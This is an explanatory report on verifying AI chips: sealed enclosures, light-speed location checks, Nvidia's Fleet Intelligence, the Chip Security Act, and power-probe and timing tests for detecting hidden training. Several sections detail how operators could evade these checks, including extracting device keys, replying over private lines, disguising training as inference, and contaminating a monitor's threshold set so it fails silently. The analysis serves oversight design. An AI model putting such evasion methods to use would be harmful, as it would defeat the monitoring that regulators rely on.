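### Prototypes and funding

Some commercial enclosures already meet the highest of the four levels in FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic devices. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four such products on sale, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had extracted a key from an older IBM coprocessor. Petrie and Aarne still think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate.

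Work on AI chips themselves is at an earlier stage. One flexHEG prototype measures a chip's power use at high resolution, which tests a source of data for the guarantee processor but not an enclosure. The company TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. A job advertisement by jonathan h on the forum LessWrong describes its product as preventing alterations to chips at the scale of nanometres, but includes no test results. These efforts, the radio prototype and the destruction tests cover separate parts of the design, but they do not show that a complete enclosure can cool a working AI chip, detect a skilled intruder and respond in time.

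Funding has been modest. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists recommended grants from a $4.1 million round. The largest was $1.2 million for the engineering company Amodo Design, and another was $461,000 for TamperSec. A later call, Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, offers $2 million to $10 million for designs, prototypes, secure enclosures and attempts to break them. Petrie and Aarne's plan for a version that works with leading AI chips would cost $10 million to $100 million.

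Proponents of flexHEG wanted the devices to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the big data centres planned for the second half of the decade. They estimate that new chips with the mechanism built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work to displace older chips at the frontier, which would miss that date. Enclosures fitted to existing hardware could come sooner, especially if they only had to show evidence of tampering. Petrie and Aarne expect that adapting seals, locks and cameras to AI data centres would take 2 to 10 person-years of work.

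### How much inspection can replace

For an agreement that only needs accurate reports, Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient, provided that nobody could alter many devices without being noticed. Shavit's sampling calculation can test this condition, with an allowance for inspectors who miss damage. If the operator has altered a share *q* of the enclosures, and an inspector who examines an altered one recognises it with probability *d*, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of *s* is about

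P = 1 − (1 − qd)^s.

The table applies the formula to a site with 10,000 enclosures, of which inspectors examine 300.

| Altered enclosures | Chance of detection if inspectors always recognise damage | If they recognise it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 26% | 14% |
| 100 | 95% | 78% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Inspection therefore strongly deters a large training run on altered chips but only weakly deters the theft of a single key. Repeating inspections helps if the damage is permanent. If inspectors check a new random sample of 300 every month and always recognise damage, their chance of catching an operator who has altered ten enclosures rises from 26% after one month to 97% after a year. For a single altered enclosure, the chance after a year is only 30%.

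The formula treats each inspector's mistakes as independent, which may be too optimistic. If a state can open and reseal an enclosure without leaving a trace that inspectors know how to find, *d* is zero and larger samples will not help. Petrie and Aarne note that people have reportedly defeated some older seals used in nuclear monitoring. They would combine several kinds of seal and sensor with cameras, so that an intruder would have to defeat all of them on many devices. They also warn that a state that helps design the enclosure could leave a weakness that only its own laboratories know how to exploit.

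Larger enclosures make a complete inspection possible. If each enclosure held a rack of 72 GPUs, 10,000 GPUs would need only 139 enclosures, and inspectors could examine them all. But an operator who opened one undetected would gain control of 72 chips, and the larger surface has more room for flaws. At the extreme, the whole data centre is the enclosure. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* relies on guards, access controls and inspections to ensure that monitoring devices are correctly installed and wired, without examining the chips' silicon in detail.

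Neither seals nor inspections stop a government that openly abandons an agreement. Such a government could assign thousands of specialists to find a way to open every enclosure, and only a response that disables the chips would then preserve the limit. Even a perfect enclosure would restrict only the chips inside it, and a state that can manufacture its own chips could start making them without the mechanism.

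## Location checks on exported chips

Location checks are closer to routine use than metered licences and sealed enclosures, which are still proposals and prototypes. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the rules by shipping chips through third countries. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that some foreign customers would have to use a tool that verifies where their chips are. At the time, Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have some safeguard against smuggling.

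A chip's location is easier to verify than its workload. The verifier makes the main measurement with its own clock, so it does not have to trust a sensor, counter or classifier on the operator's premises, although it still has to trust the chip's device key.

### Distance from a timed reply

O'Gara and colleagues describe the basic method. A landmark, which is a server in a known place, sends the chip a nonce over the internet. The chip signs the nonce with its device key and returns it. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

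No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km a second. The message has to go both ways, so a reply that takes *t* seconds comes from a chip no farther away than

300,000 × t ÷ 2 km.

If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel from a server to a chip and back, the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server, because the signal can't travel faster than light in a vacuum. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, so if the whole route is fibre, the chip is within about 1,000 km.

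The operator can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply or sending it by a longer route, but cannot make it look closer, because the chip cannot sign the random nonce before receiving it. Network congestion, winding cables and signing time also add apparent distance. Each millisecond of signing adds 150 km to the distance limit, and a reply that takes more than about 133 milliseconds could have come from anywhere on Earth. Since interference and congestion only add time, the verifier can send many challenges and use the fastest reply.

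O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the regulator should assume a chip is in a restricted location if the measurements cannot rule that out. Slow replies are then little help to a smuggler, but an honest owner with a poor connection also comes under suspicion.

The required reply time depends on which locations the verifier wants to rule out. Hainan, China's large southern island, is more than 1,900 km from Singapore. A reply that reaches a landmark in Singapore within 12 milliseconds comes from at most 1,800 km away, so the chip is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. Hanoi is roughly 130 km from the Chinese border, so proving that a chip there is outside China would require a landmark in the city and a reply within about 0.9 milliseconds, including signing time. For sites near a border, O'Gara and colleagues suggest also using satellite signals. Ordinary GPS is easy to fake, but some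 newer services authenticate their signals. The chip's owner would need to install an antenna to receive them.

Several landmarks can narrow the area, because each defines a circle around itself and the chip must be inside all the circles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. In fibre, that error corresponds to only a third of a millisecond.

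### Fast routes, false clocks and copied keys

The light-speed limit is usually too loose to give a precise position, so many systems estimate distance from how long messages normally take. These estimates can be wrong in the smuggler's favour. For example, internet replies from 500 km away might normally take 10 milliseconds because the cables are indirect and busy. A chip 1,000 km away with a private, direct fibre line could reply just as quickly, and the verifier would place it at half its true distance. O'Gara and colleagues list private lines and satellite links as possible ways to reply faster than the verifier expects. A limit based on the speed of light in fibre has a similar weakness, because radio signals travel through air at almost the full speed of light. Only the limit based on the full speed of light, which is 1,500 km for a 10-millisecond reply, holds whatever route the message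 takes.

An attacker could also interfere with the landmarks. A landmark whose clock runs slow records a shorter round trip, which makes every chip look closer. An attacker could also take a landmark out of use by overloading it with traffic, or corrupt the measurements that the verifier uses to convert time into distance. O'Gara and colleagues recommend using many well-protected landmarks and repeated measurements, and they cite a protocol that still works when a certain share of the landmarks are compromised.

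None of these precautions helps if the device key leaves the chip, because the timing shows only how far away the key is. Suppose a smuggler takes a registered GPU from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. If the key is still inside the GPU, a computer in Singapore could forward the challenge to it, but the round trip would add at least 17 milliseconds. If the smuggler has extracted the key, the computer in Singapore can sign the challenge itself and answer immediately. The landmark would then receive a valid signature and measure the short distance to that computer instead of the distance to the GPU.

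The location check does not use the GPU's activity counters, so an operator who controls the host's software but cannot extract the key gains nothing by altering them. Location is therefore one of the few facts about a chip that a verifier could establish remotely even if the owner can falsify all its other telemetry.

### What Fleet Intelligence reads and signs

Nvidia first presented its tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional maintenance service to help data centres spot overheating, wasted capacity and failing parts. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends readings to an Nvidia cloud service, which displays them on a dashboard. The agent cannot change GPU settings, and Nvidia planned to publish its source code so that customers could inspect it.

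When NVIDIA made the service generally available, it described two kinds of information. The first is telemetry on the host, the network, the GPUs and the GPU-to-GPU links, including power, temperature, utilisation and errors. The second is an integrity check, which uses the GPU's attestation and runs daily or on demand.

| Information | Where it comes from | Protection that Nvidia describes |
|---|---|---|
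| Integrity of Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs | Measurements made by the GPU | The GPU signs them, and Nvidia checks them |
| Integrity of older Hopper GPUs | Not available, because the service does not support attestation for them | None |
| Power, temperature, utilisation and errors | The agent on the customer's server | A published agent that customers can inspect, but no signature from the GPU |
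| Location group | The customer's entry on the dashboard | None |

NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* says that a new machine first appears in the location-verification tool as "Unassigned". The customer then assigns it by hand to a "compute zone", such as a data centre, a state or a country. A smuggler could therefore assign a machine in Shenzhen to the zone for Singapore.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service also uses message delays to assess whether chips are at authorised sites. Neither the user guide nor the launch post describes such a check. If it exists, its strength depends on which message Nvidia times. A message signed inside the GPU would tie the measurement to that chip, while one from the agent would show only that some computer running the software is nearby. Blackwell and Vera Rubin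 GPUs can already sign evidence for the integrity check, so a timed version seems feasible if they can sign quickly enough. Until Nvidia publishes the method, outsiders cannot judge how well it would resist a smuggler.

The customer controls whether the agent runs. According to the guide, the customer installs it and connects it to the service with an enrolment token, which they can later revoke. Customers also choose how long the service keeps their data (365 days by default) and can mute alerts for the whole fleet. These options are normal in a maintenance tool, but an auditor would want to control them.

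The GPU keeps running if someone stops the software agent. Tom's Hardware points out that Nvidia could not use the software to switch off GPUs it found in China, although the data might help the company work out how they got there.

### The requirement for overseas cloud companies

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Customers would use the tool to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls. Nvidia would also continue to check customers' sites in person after delivery.

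Some of this was already under way. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) had relayed a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. Still, Bloomberg described the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, as cited in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The announcement came the day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress over reports that the company's most advanced chips had reached China.

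Nvidia said that the service covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about 0.5% of the frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide. Voltgrid News notes that the announcement gave no starting date, list of chip models or penalty for companies that refuse. The choice of models matters because a neocloud that owns only Hopper GPUs could install the agent and still provide no signed evidence.

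When the service was optional, a missing report might only have meant that the customer had no use for the dashboard. Once reports are a condition of sale, Nvidia can ask why they stopped and refuse to supply more chips. That gives a strong incentive to keep reporting to a company that wants to keep buying, but not to a front company that planned to order once and disappear.

Customers may accept the requirement if it speeds up their orders. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, head of sales at the server supplier International Computer Concepts, which has a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that new American export rules were "vilifying an entire region" and delaying honest customers, but he would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped get shipments approved.

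### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representative Bill Huizenga and Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to the bill's findings, in a text from the House Select Committee on China, the bill could help loosen export controls as well as enforce them. If the government could detect smuggling, it might allow larger and faster shipments to more countries.

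That text defines a "chip security mechanism" as a "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". This covers almost any safeguard, including a door lock. Later versions added examples, and a July 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee lists periodic on-site audits first.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). The main provisions, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), now include periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site as an option. Rehman reads the bill as listing about four options, any one of which is enough, and letting the Commerce Department choose among them. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026)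 lists the alternatives as inspections, attestations by companies, and "pings", in which a GPU signals its location when it comes online.

These alternatives provide very different evidence. A signed ping depends on the device key and on honest landmarks. A company's attestation depends on the company's honesty, unless a chip's signature supports it. An audit depends on the inspector and on surprise. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so an operator who knew the date could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. Shavit's inspection plan avoids this problem by using random samples. An operator expecting an audit might also bring chips back for the day, although returning a large shipment from another country would be difficult.

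The revision lengthened the bill's deadlines. The table follows Rehman's comparison and adds the latest dates that would apply if the bill became law in December 2026.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mechanism on every covered chip that is exported or transferred abroad | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| A rule on reporting possible diversion and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
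| An assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| A requirement to use the stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if judged appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

The first requirement applies "to the maximum extent practicable" and covers only techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. The Commerce Department could therefore start with audits or existing software and postpone more secure hardware until the end of the decade. The requirement also appears to take effect when somebody exports or transfers a chip, so it would not cover chips that are already abroad and stay where they are.

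The reporting rule may turn out to be the strongest part. It would require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism still can't confirm, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, that a chip has not been illegally diverted. It would also require reports of attempts to disable or deceive the mechanism. An operator could no longer treat a missing reply as a private technical problem. A smuggler might still blame hardware faults, so BIS would need to ask for the broken chips.

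Another provision would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants this to be compulsory, partly because a future treaty could use the records.

### The bill's position in December 2026

The Chip Security Act's best route into law was the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill. In November, Newsroom America listed the Chip Security Act as one of three chip-security bills that might be added to the defence bill.

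On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills on chip sales to China, an endorsement that Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) calls significant. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills to the defense bill. The best known, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months.

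The text of the combined defence bill, the House Rules Committee's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. The next day, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported in *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026) that the bill would tighten restrictions on chip exports to China. These reports make it likely, but not certain, that the bill includes the location provisions, and the wording may have changed since March. Huizenga offered a version as an amendment in mid-2026, and that text, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, opens with an assessment of possible mechanisms.

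### Is it feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's own representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's account of an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

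Foster's recollection alone would be weak evidence, but Nvidia has since announced that it will require a location tool, and the March text accepts inspections as an alternative. The bill as a whole is therefore feasible. The association's objection is stronger against signed pings from every chip. O'Gara and colleagues list as open questions how accurate the method would be in different regions, how well it would scale to millions of chips and how it could work in data centres deliberately cut off from the internet. Nobody has published a test of such a system against a determined smuggler.

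### Backdoors, kill switches and surveillance

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that mandatory location verification would create new weaknesses in chips and the systems that use them. The risk depends on the design. A function that only signs a nonce gives an intruder no way to command the GPU, and recent Nvidia GPUs already have signing functions. An agent on every server is a larger risk, because a faulty or malicious update could spread across the fleet. Publishing the agent's code helps customers look for flaws, but they may still miss some.

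In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, publicly argued that kill switches (built-in means of disabling a chip remotely) and backdoors would give hackers and hostile states a single point to attack. He rejected the comparison with "find my phone" features because the phone's owner controls them. When it presented Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia repeated that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

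A location check does not need a kill switch, because it can inform a regulator without being able to stop the chip. But it is reasonable to worry that one could be added later. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he planned a stricter bill under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate, verified before a chip could connect. O'Gara and colleagues also mention chips that limit their own operation in prohibited places. Designers could reduce the worry by separating the reporting function from anything that controls the chip and letting customers confirm the separation. Reber's distinction about control is harder to apply now that Nvidia plans to make its optional tool compulsory for some customers.

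China raised the same fear as a buyer. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market under American export limits. The regulator cited calls in the United States for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control.

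A customer cannot easily check such a denial while much of the firmware is closed. The Soviet Union had the same problem with American seismometers, and the remedies are similar. The customer could relay each challenge and reply through open software, and so see everything that leaves the building. The messages would be too short to carry much stolen data, although Simmons showed that even a signature can hide a few bits. The customer would still want to inspect the part of the GPU that does the signing.

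Reber cited the Clipper chip as a warning. The US government proposed this encryption chip for telephones in 1993. Each chip had a key that the government could recover from two agencies to listen to calls. Critics objected to the surveillance and to the risk of storing so many keys. Few customers wanted the chip, and the government had abandoned the plan by 1996.

In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze found a flaw in how the chip protected the field that let the government identify the right key. The only protection was a 16-bit checksum, so after about 65,000 random attempts a user could find a false field that the receiving chip accepted. The call was still encrypted, but the government could not decrypt it. The attack let the chip's own users escape monitoring, without letting outsiders listen to calls. Evasion by the chip's own users is also the main danger for a location check.

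The Clipper chip is a better precedent for the commercial risks of a location check than for the claim that it would expose customers' secrets. Clipper required the government to hold keys that unlocked private conversations, whereas a location check needs only a chip's public key. But foreign buyers may avoid a product they associate with American surveillance, even if the mechanism reveals very little, and some may turn to suppliers not subject to American law.

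A timed reply reveals a chip's identity and approximate location. Fleet Intelligence also collects data on utilisation, power use and faults. Nvidia could use this data to learn how busy a cloud company is and when it expands. Nvidia did not say in its announcement whether BIS could see the data outside audits. A regulator that only wants to catch smugglers could ask for the timed replies and leave the other data with the customer.

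### What an address leaves unknown

A chip's precise location does not show who is using it. A company in China can rent GPUs in Malaysia remotely, and the chips will correctly report that they are in Malaysia. BIS addressed this problem separately in November 2026 with rules on remote access. The rules require licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher. To enforce a ban on remote users, a regulator needs to know who the cloud company's customers are, and a customer may hide behind a subsidiary or a reseller.

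At an accuracy of 20 miles, the method also cannot distinguish between neighbouring data centres. An owner could move chips across a city from an approved company to a prohibited one without changing the result. Inspectors could detect the move by visiting each site and comparing the chips' serial numbers with the register.

Location checks also do not show what a chip is doing. They would not detect a forbidden training run on GPUs in an approved building. Under a treaty that limits AI training, they would mainly help confirm that registered chips are still where inspectors can visit them.

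Fleet Intelligence already collects some of the readings that Rahman and Tajdari's training detector uses, so Nvidia could in principle add such a detector to the service. But unless the GPU signs those readings, a cloud company could report its chips' location truthfully and still send false readings about what the chips are computing.

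## Measurements that do not rely on the chip's own reports

A location check works even if the operator falsifies every counter on the chip, because the verifier times the reply with its own clock. Three studies published in 2026 check the chip's workload, also without relying on its counters. In two of them, the verifier clamps its own sensor to the GPU's power cable. In the third, it gives the GPU a calculation and times the answer. All of these methods could be used on chips already in service.

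### A current probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp measured current with a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that picks up the magnetic field around a cable. They clamped it around the auxiliary power cables of one Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU, and took about ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. The coil measures only current, but it does so about ten million times as often as Rahman and Tajdari's detector reads Nvidia's counters.

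The coil responds only to changes in current, so it cannot show whether a chip is drawing a steady 650 watts or 250. The detector therefore relies on the pattern of changes. The clearest sign of training is a brief drop in current at the end of each step, during the optimizer update, when the chip adjusts the model's weights. The current drops because the update mostly moves data in and out of memory.

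Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 recordings of undisguised work. They ran 17 open models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, through inference and three kinds of training, and included 25 non-AI conditions, such as an idle chip. Their detector, like the on-chip detector, uses two random forests in sequence. When tested on models it had not been trained on, it classified 97% of recordings correctly. Always guessing "training" would have been correct 55% of the time.

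The very fast sampling was largely unnecessary. Almost all of the signal lay below 20,000 cycles a second, and accuracy was still about 95% with 1/256 as many readings. A practical probe could therefore be much cheaper than the laboratory one.

Another 680 recordings covered four ways of disguising training as inference. Gargiulo and Kulp left each disguise out of the examples in turn and tested the detector on it. The detector caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the four. Detection fell to 48–88% (a 95% confidence interval) for the fourth, which mixed a light form of fine-tuning with long stretches of inference. The optimizer update took up only about 1% of each of these recordings, so it barely affected measurements averaged over five seconds. The detector did better with an unfamiliar model than with an unfamiliar disguise, catching 86–100% when the examples included this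 disguise but not the particular model.

An added rule raised detection of the fourth disguise to at least 98%. It detects the update itself, which appears as a short, deep dip in the current during which the remaining fluctuations are mostly slow. Gargiulo and Kulp devised the rule after finding this weakness, so the result shows that a verifier can counter a disguise it has studied, but not how well the detector would do against a new one. The rule also added some false alarms on recordings they had not used to set its threshold.

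The on-chip detector caught a similar disguise 43% of the time, and it needed 15 to 60 seconds of readings. The probe seems to make this kind of evasion harder, but the two studies used different chips and different versions of the disguise. Rahman and Tajdari also tested 20 families of disguise, while the other study tested four.

Kimpson later built both versions of the detector from the published recordings and tested them on new ones. The version with disguised examples caught all three runs in which training shared the GPU with inference, but it also mistook all prompt reading for training. The version without them flagged only 2.4% of the prompt-reading windows, but missed one of the three runs completely. Kimpson's equipment sampled more slowly and filtered the signal differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. A verifier who used a published detector at a new site would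 face the same uncertainty.

### Comparing the chip with its declaration

A detector built from examples of forbidden work can miss work disguised in ways those examples do not cover. Scher and Thiergart describe an alternative in which inspectors get temporary access to the operator's hardware and record the work the operator is allowed to do. The verifier then flags anything that departs from those recordings. To avoid being flagged, an operator would have to make training resemble a particular declared job, which is harder than making it look unlike training.

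Kimpson tested this approach by making 23.4 hours of recordings with a current probe on one H200. The declared work was idling and the two stages of inference: reading the prompt (prefill) and generating the answer (decode). The detector is an isolation forest, which makes random cuts through the recorded measurements until each five-second window is separated from the rest. A window that differs from the others takes few cuts to separate, so it gets a high score. Kimpson used further recordings of declared work to set the alarm threshold, choosing the score that 95% of their windows fell below. The detector received no examples of training workloads.

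It nevertheless flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained hidden training, across five ways of hiding it. In a more realistic test, Kimpson ran it continuously on a day of recordings in which short episodes of training alternated with declared inference. It detected all 188 complete episodes, which lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work that day. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, and the alarm came during that idle time. The other 28.5 minutes were decode, with no prefill. The monitor raised no alarms during decode, but a test that short is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 alarms an hour. If one alarm in 8.35 idle hours reflects the true rate, 10,000 idle GPUs would set off about 1,200 alarms an hour, which would be a burden.

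An alarm is also less informative than one from a training detector, because it shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be a climate simulation rather than training. When Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time, and he could not distinguish this work from training by the scores. The monitor also flagged a run that calculated updates to a model and discarded them all. Kimpson therefore compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but does not establish a violation.

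The margin between declared and hidden work was thin. The threshold was 0.629, and windows from the hidden run that most resembled declared work scored as low as 0.658. Variation in honestly declared work could close much of that gap. Separately, Kimpson built a smaller reference from about four minutes of decode on one day. That reference flagged 29% of the decode windows from other days, compared with 11% of the remaining windows from the same run. A reference that covered several days worked much better.

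### When the reference recording is wrong

The reference is the set of recordings that define normal work. Kimpson's reference has two parts: the *fit*, from which the detector learns what declared work looks like, and the *threshold set*, which determines how unusual a window must be to trigger an alarm. A mistake in either part can ruin the monitor without the verifier noticing.

If inspectors forget to record the idle chip and idling is missing from both parts, the detector classifies idling as abnormal and the alarm sounds almost every time the chip is idle. Kimpson calls this a loud failure because the verifier can tell that something is wrong.

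The monitor can fail silently, without anyone cheating, if the inspectors leave idling out of the fit but include it in the threshold set. Idling still gets high scores, and these raise the threshold above the scores for hidden training. In Kimpson's test, the threshold rose from 0.629 to 0.786, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training while raising no alarms on declared work.

An operator can also cause a silent failure by training while the inspectors record the threshold set. The threshold is the score that 95% of windows in that set fall below, so once training makes up about 5% of the set, the threshold rises into the range of the training scores. Kimpson's threshold set had 340 windows, about 28 minutes of work. Adding 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, was enough to hide the best-disguised run completely.

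| Fault in the reference | Effect on hidden training | Alarms on declared work | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idling is missing from both parts | The monitor still flags it | Almost constant while the chip idles | Loud |
| Idling is only in the threshold set | The monitor misses all 188 episodes | None | Silent |
| Training makes up 5% of the threshold set | The monitor misses the best-disguised run | No increase | Silent |
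| Full fine-tuning makes up 7% of the fit | The monitor misses other full fine-tuning | No increase | Silent |

The verifier can test a quiet monitor by openly running training on the chip. This test exposed the fault in the monitor whose threshold set contained only idling, which flagged just 0.17% of the open training. But the monitor whose threshold set contained 5% training flagged more than 99% of the open training and still missed the disguised run. The disguised run scores only just above the correct threshold, so a slightly raised threshold misses it, while open training still scores well above the raised threshold. Passing the test therefore shows that a monitor can detect work at least as unusual as the test run, but not that it can detect work that looks more normal.

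The verifier can build the monitor without examples of disguised training, but it needs some to check that the monitor works. To produce test runs that closely resemble declared work, it again has to guess what the operator might try, which takes away part of the method's advantage.

Inspectors would also have to make sure that the operator could not train during the recordings. They could load software that they had checked themselves, but to know that the chip was running only that software, they would need a trustworthy start-up process and perhaps attestation, at least during recording. Kimpson compares the problem to a nuclear disarmament method in which inspectors check each warhead against a reference warhead, and the hard part is showing that the reference is genuine. Baker and colleagues suggest recording permitted work on the verifier's own hardware. That keeps the operator away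 from the reference, but works only if the verifier's chips and the operator's produce sufficiently similar signals.

### Timing a chip that nobody trusts

Monfared and colleagues assume the hardest case, in which the operator may have altered both the host computer and the GPU's firmware. The verifier sends the GPU a calculation that includes a nonce, checks the answer and measures how long it took. If another job is using the same part of the chip, the answer should arrive late. The four tests load different parts of the chip.

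| Test | Calculation | What a late answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Try random inputs until one produces a hash below a target | Other work is using the memory and general-purpose processors |
| Delay function | Square a large number many times, each time using the last result | Other work is using the general-purpose processors |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply large matrices until a result meets a target | Other work is using the tensor cores, which do most AI arithmetic |
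| Memory test | Hash pieces of a large block of random data that should be in the GPU's memory | The data are no longer there, perhaps because a model has taken their place |

The hash puzzle illustrates both the principle and its main weakness. If the GPU tries *R* inputs a second and each succeeds with probability *p*, the average time to a solution is

1 ÷ (R × p) seconds.

If another job takes half of the GPU's capacity, *R* halves and the average time doubles. But luck can make a single puzzle take much more or less time than average. After 100 puzzles, the measured average still typically varies by about 10%, so the verifier could detect a job that used half the chip fairly quickly but would need thousands of puzzles to detect one that used 2%. The delay function's times vary much less because every chip has to do the same number of steps in order.

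The memory test gave the clearest result. Monfared and colleagues placed 60 gigabytes of random data in the memory of an H100 and asked for hashes of it at unpredictable moments. The GPU took at least 350 milliseconds longer to answer when it had to fetch the data from the host's memory. Loading a 72-billion-parameter language model pushed some of the random data out of the GPU's memory and visibly delayed the answers. Smaller models left the data in place and caused less delay.

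These measurements show how busy the chip is and whether its memory is free, but not what it is doing. A large inference service and a training run may slow the answers by similar amounts. Monfared and colleagues say their tests do not prove the chip ran any particular program, and they leave formal thresholds and error rates for later work. Small rounding differences identify the type of GPU that answered, but not the individual chip, so an identical GPU that the verifier did not know about could answer for the one under test.

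The tests also interfere with legitimate work. The first three use extra power and slow down a legitimate model if they run continuously. The memory test uses little power, but it fills 60 gigabytes, most of an H100's memory, which an inference service needs for its own model. The test would be most useful for chips that the operator has declared idle, because a chip that constantly keeps the random data in its memory has little room left to train a large model.

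### How much work a trusted meter can miss

Rules on training runs often limit the amount of computation, which external sensors measure poorly. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much undeclared work could go undetected by a power meter, assuming that nobody can falsify the meter's readings and that the verifier has confirmed the declared work by other means.

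The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. On an Nvidia A100, one 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers involved. The verifier has to allow for expensive declared work, so an operator whose declared work is cheap can spend the difference on something else. Uncertainty about the power that the chip uses for other purposes leaves a further margin. The most that could be hidden is

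(highest cost − lowest cost) × declared work + spare overhead energy,

all divided by the energy cost of a hidden operation. In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. Per operation the chip could have performed at full speed, the first term is 0.42 × 1.09 = 0.46 picojoules, and the overhead adds 0.13. A hidden 8-bit operation can cost as little as 0.51 picojoules, so the limit is

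0.59 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 1.16.

The meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to as much as 116% of the chip's capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones. It is an upper limit, and there may be no single schedule that reaches it. The best schedule that Kimpson and colleagues ran hid 41%.

The limit would fall sharply, to 5.9%, if the verifier repeated the declared work on its own hardware, knew the chip's clock speed, could assume that the hidden work resembles one kind of language-model calculation, and could rule out a cold, idle chip. No verifier can reliably observe the clock speed today, and without it, repeating the work barely helps. Even 5.9% is about twenty times the share of a 10,000-GPU data centre's yearly capacity that a run of 10^24 FLOP would use.

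External power readings are therefore better for detecting a forbidden kind of work than for measuring the total amount of work. The energy figures also come from the A100's own counter, which Kimpson and colleagues trusted as a laboratory instrument. An external meter would introduce its own calibration error and would also count the power used for cooling and power conversion.

### What the verifier still has to protect

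Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that a probe would need access to the site, its own protection against tampering, and probably continuous on-site monitoring. The conditions that Rahman and Tajdari placed on the chip would apply to the verifier's equipment.

| | Nvidia's counters | Current probe | Timing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the instrument | The operator, through the host and firmware | The verifier, if its seal holds | The verifier has the clock, and the operator has the chip that answers |
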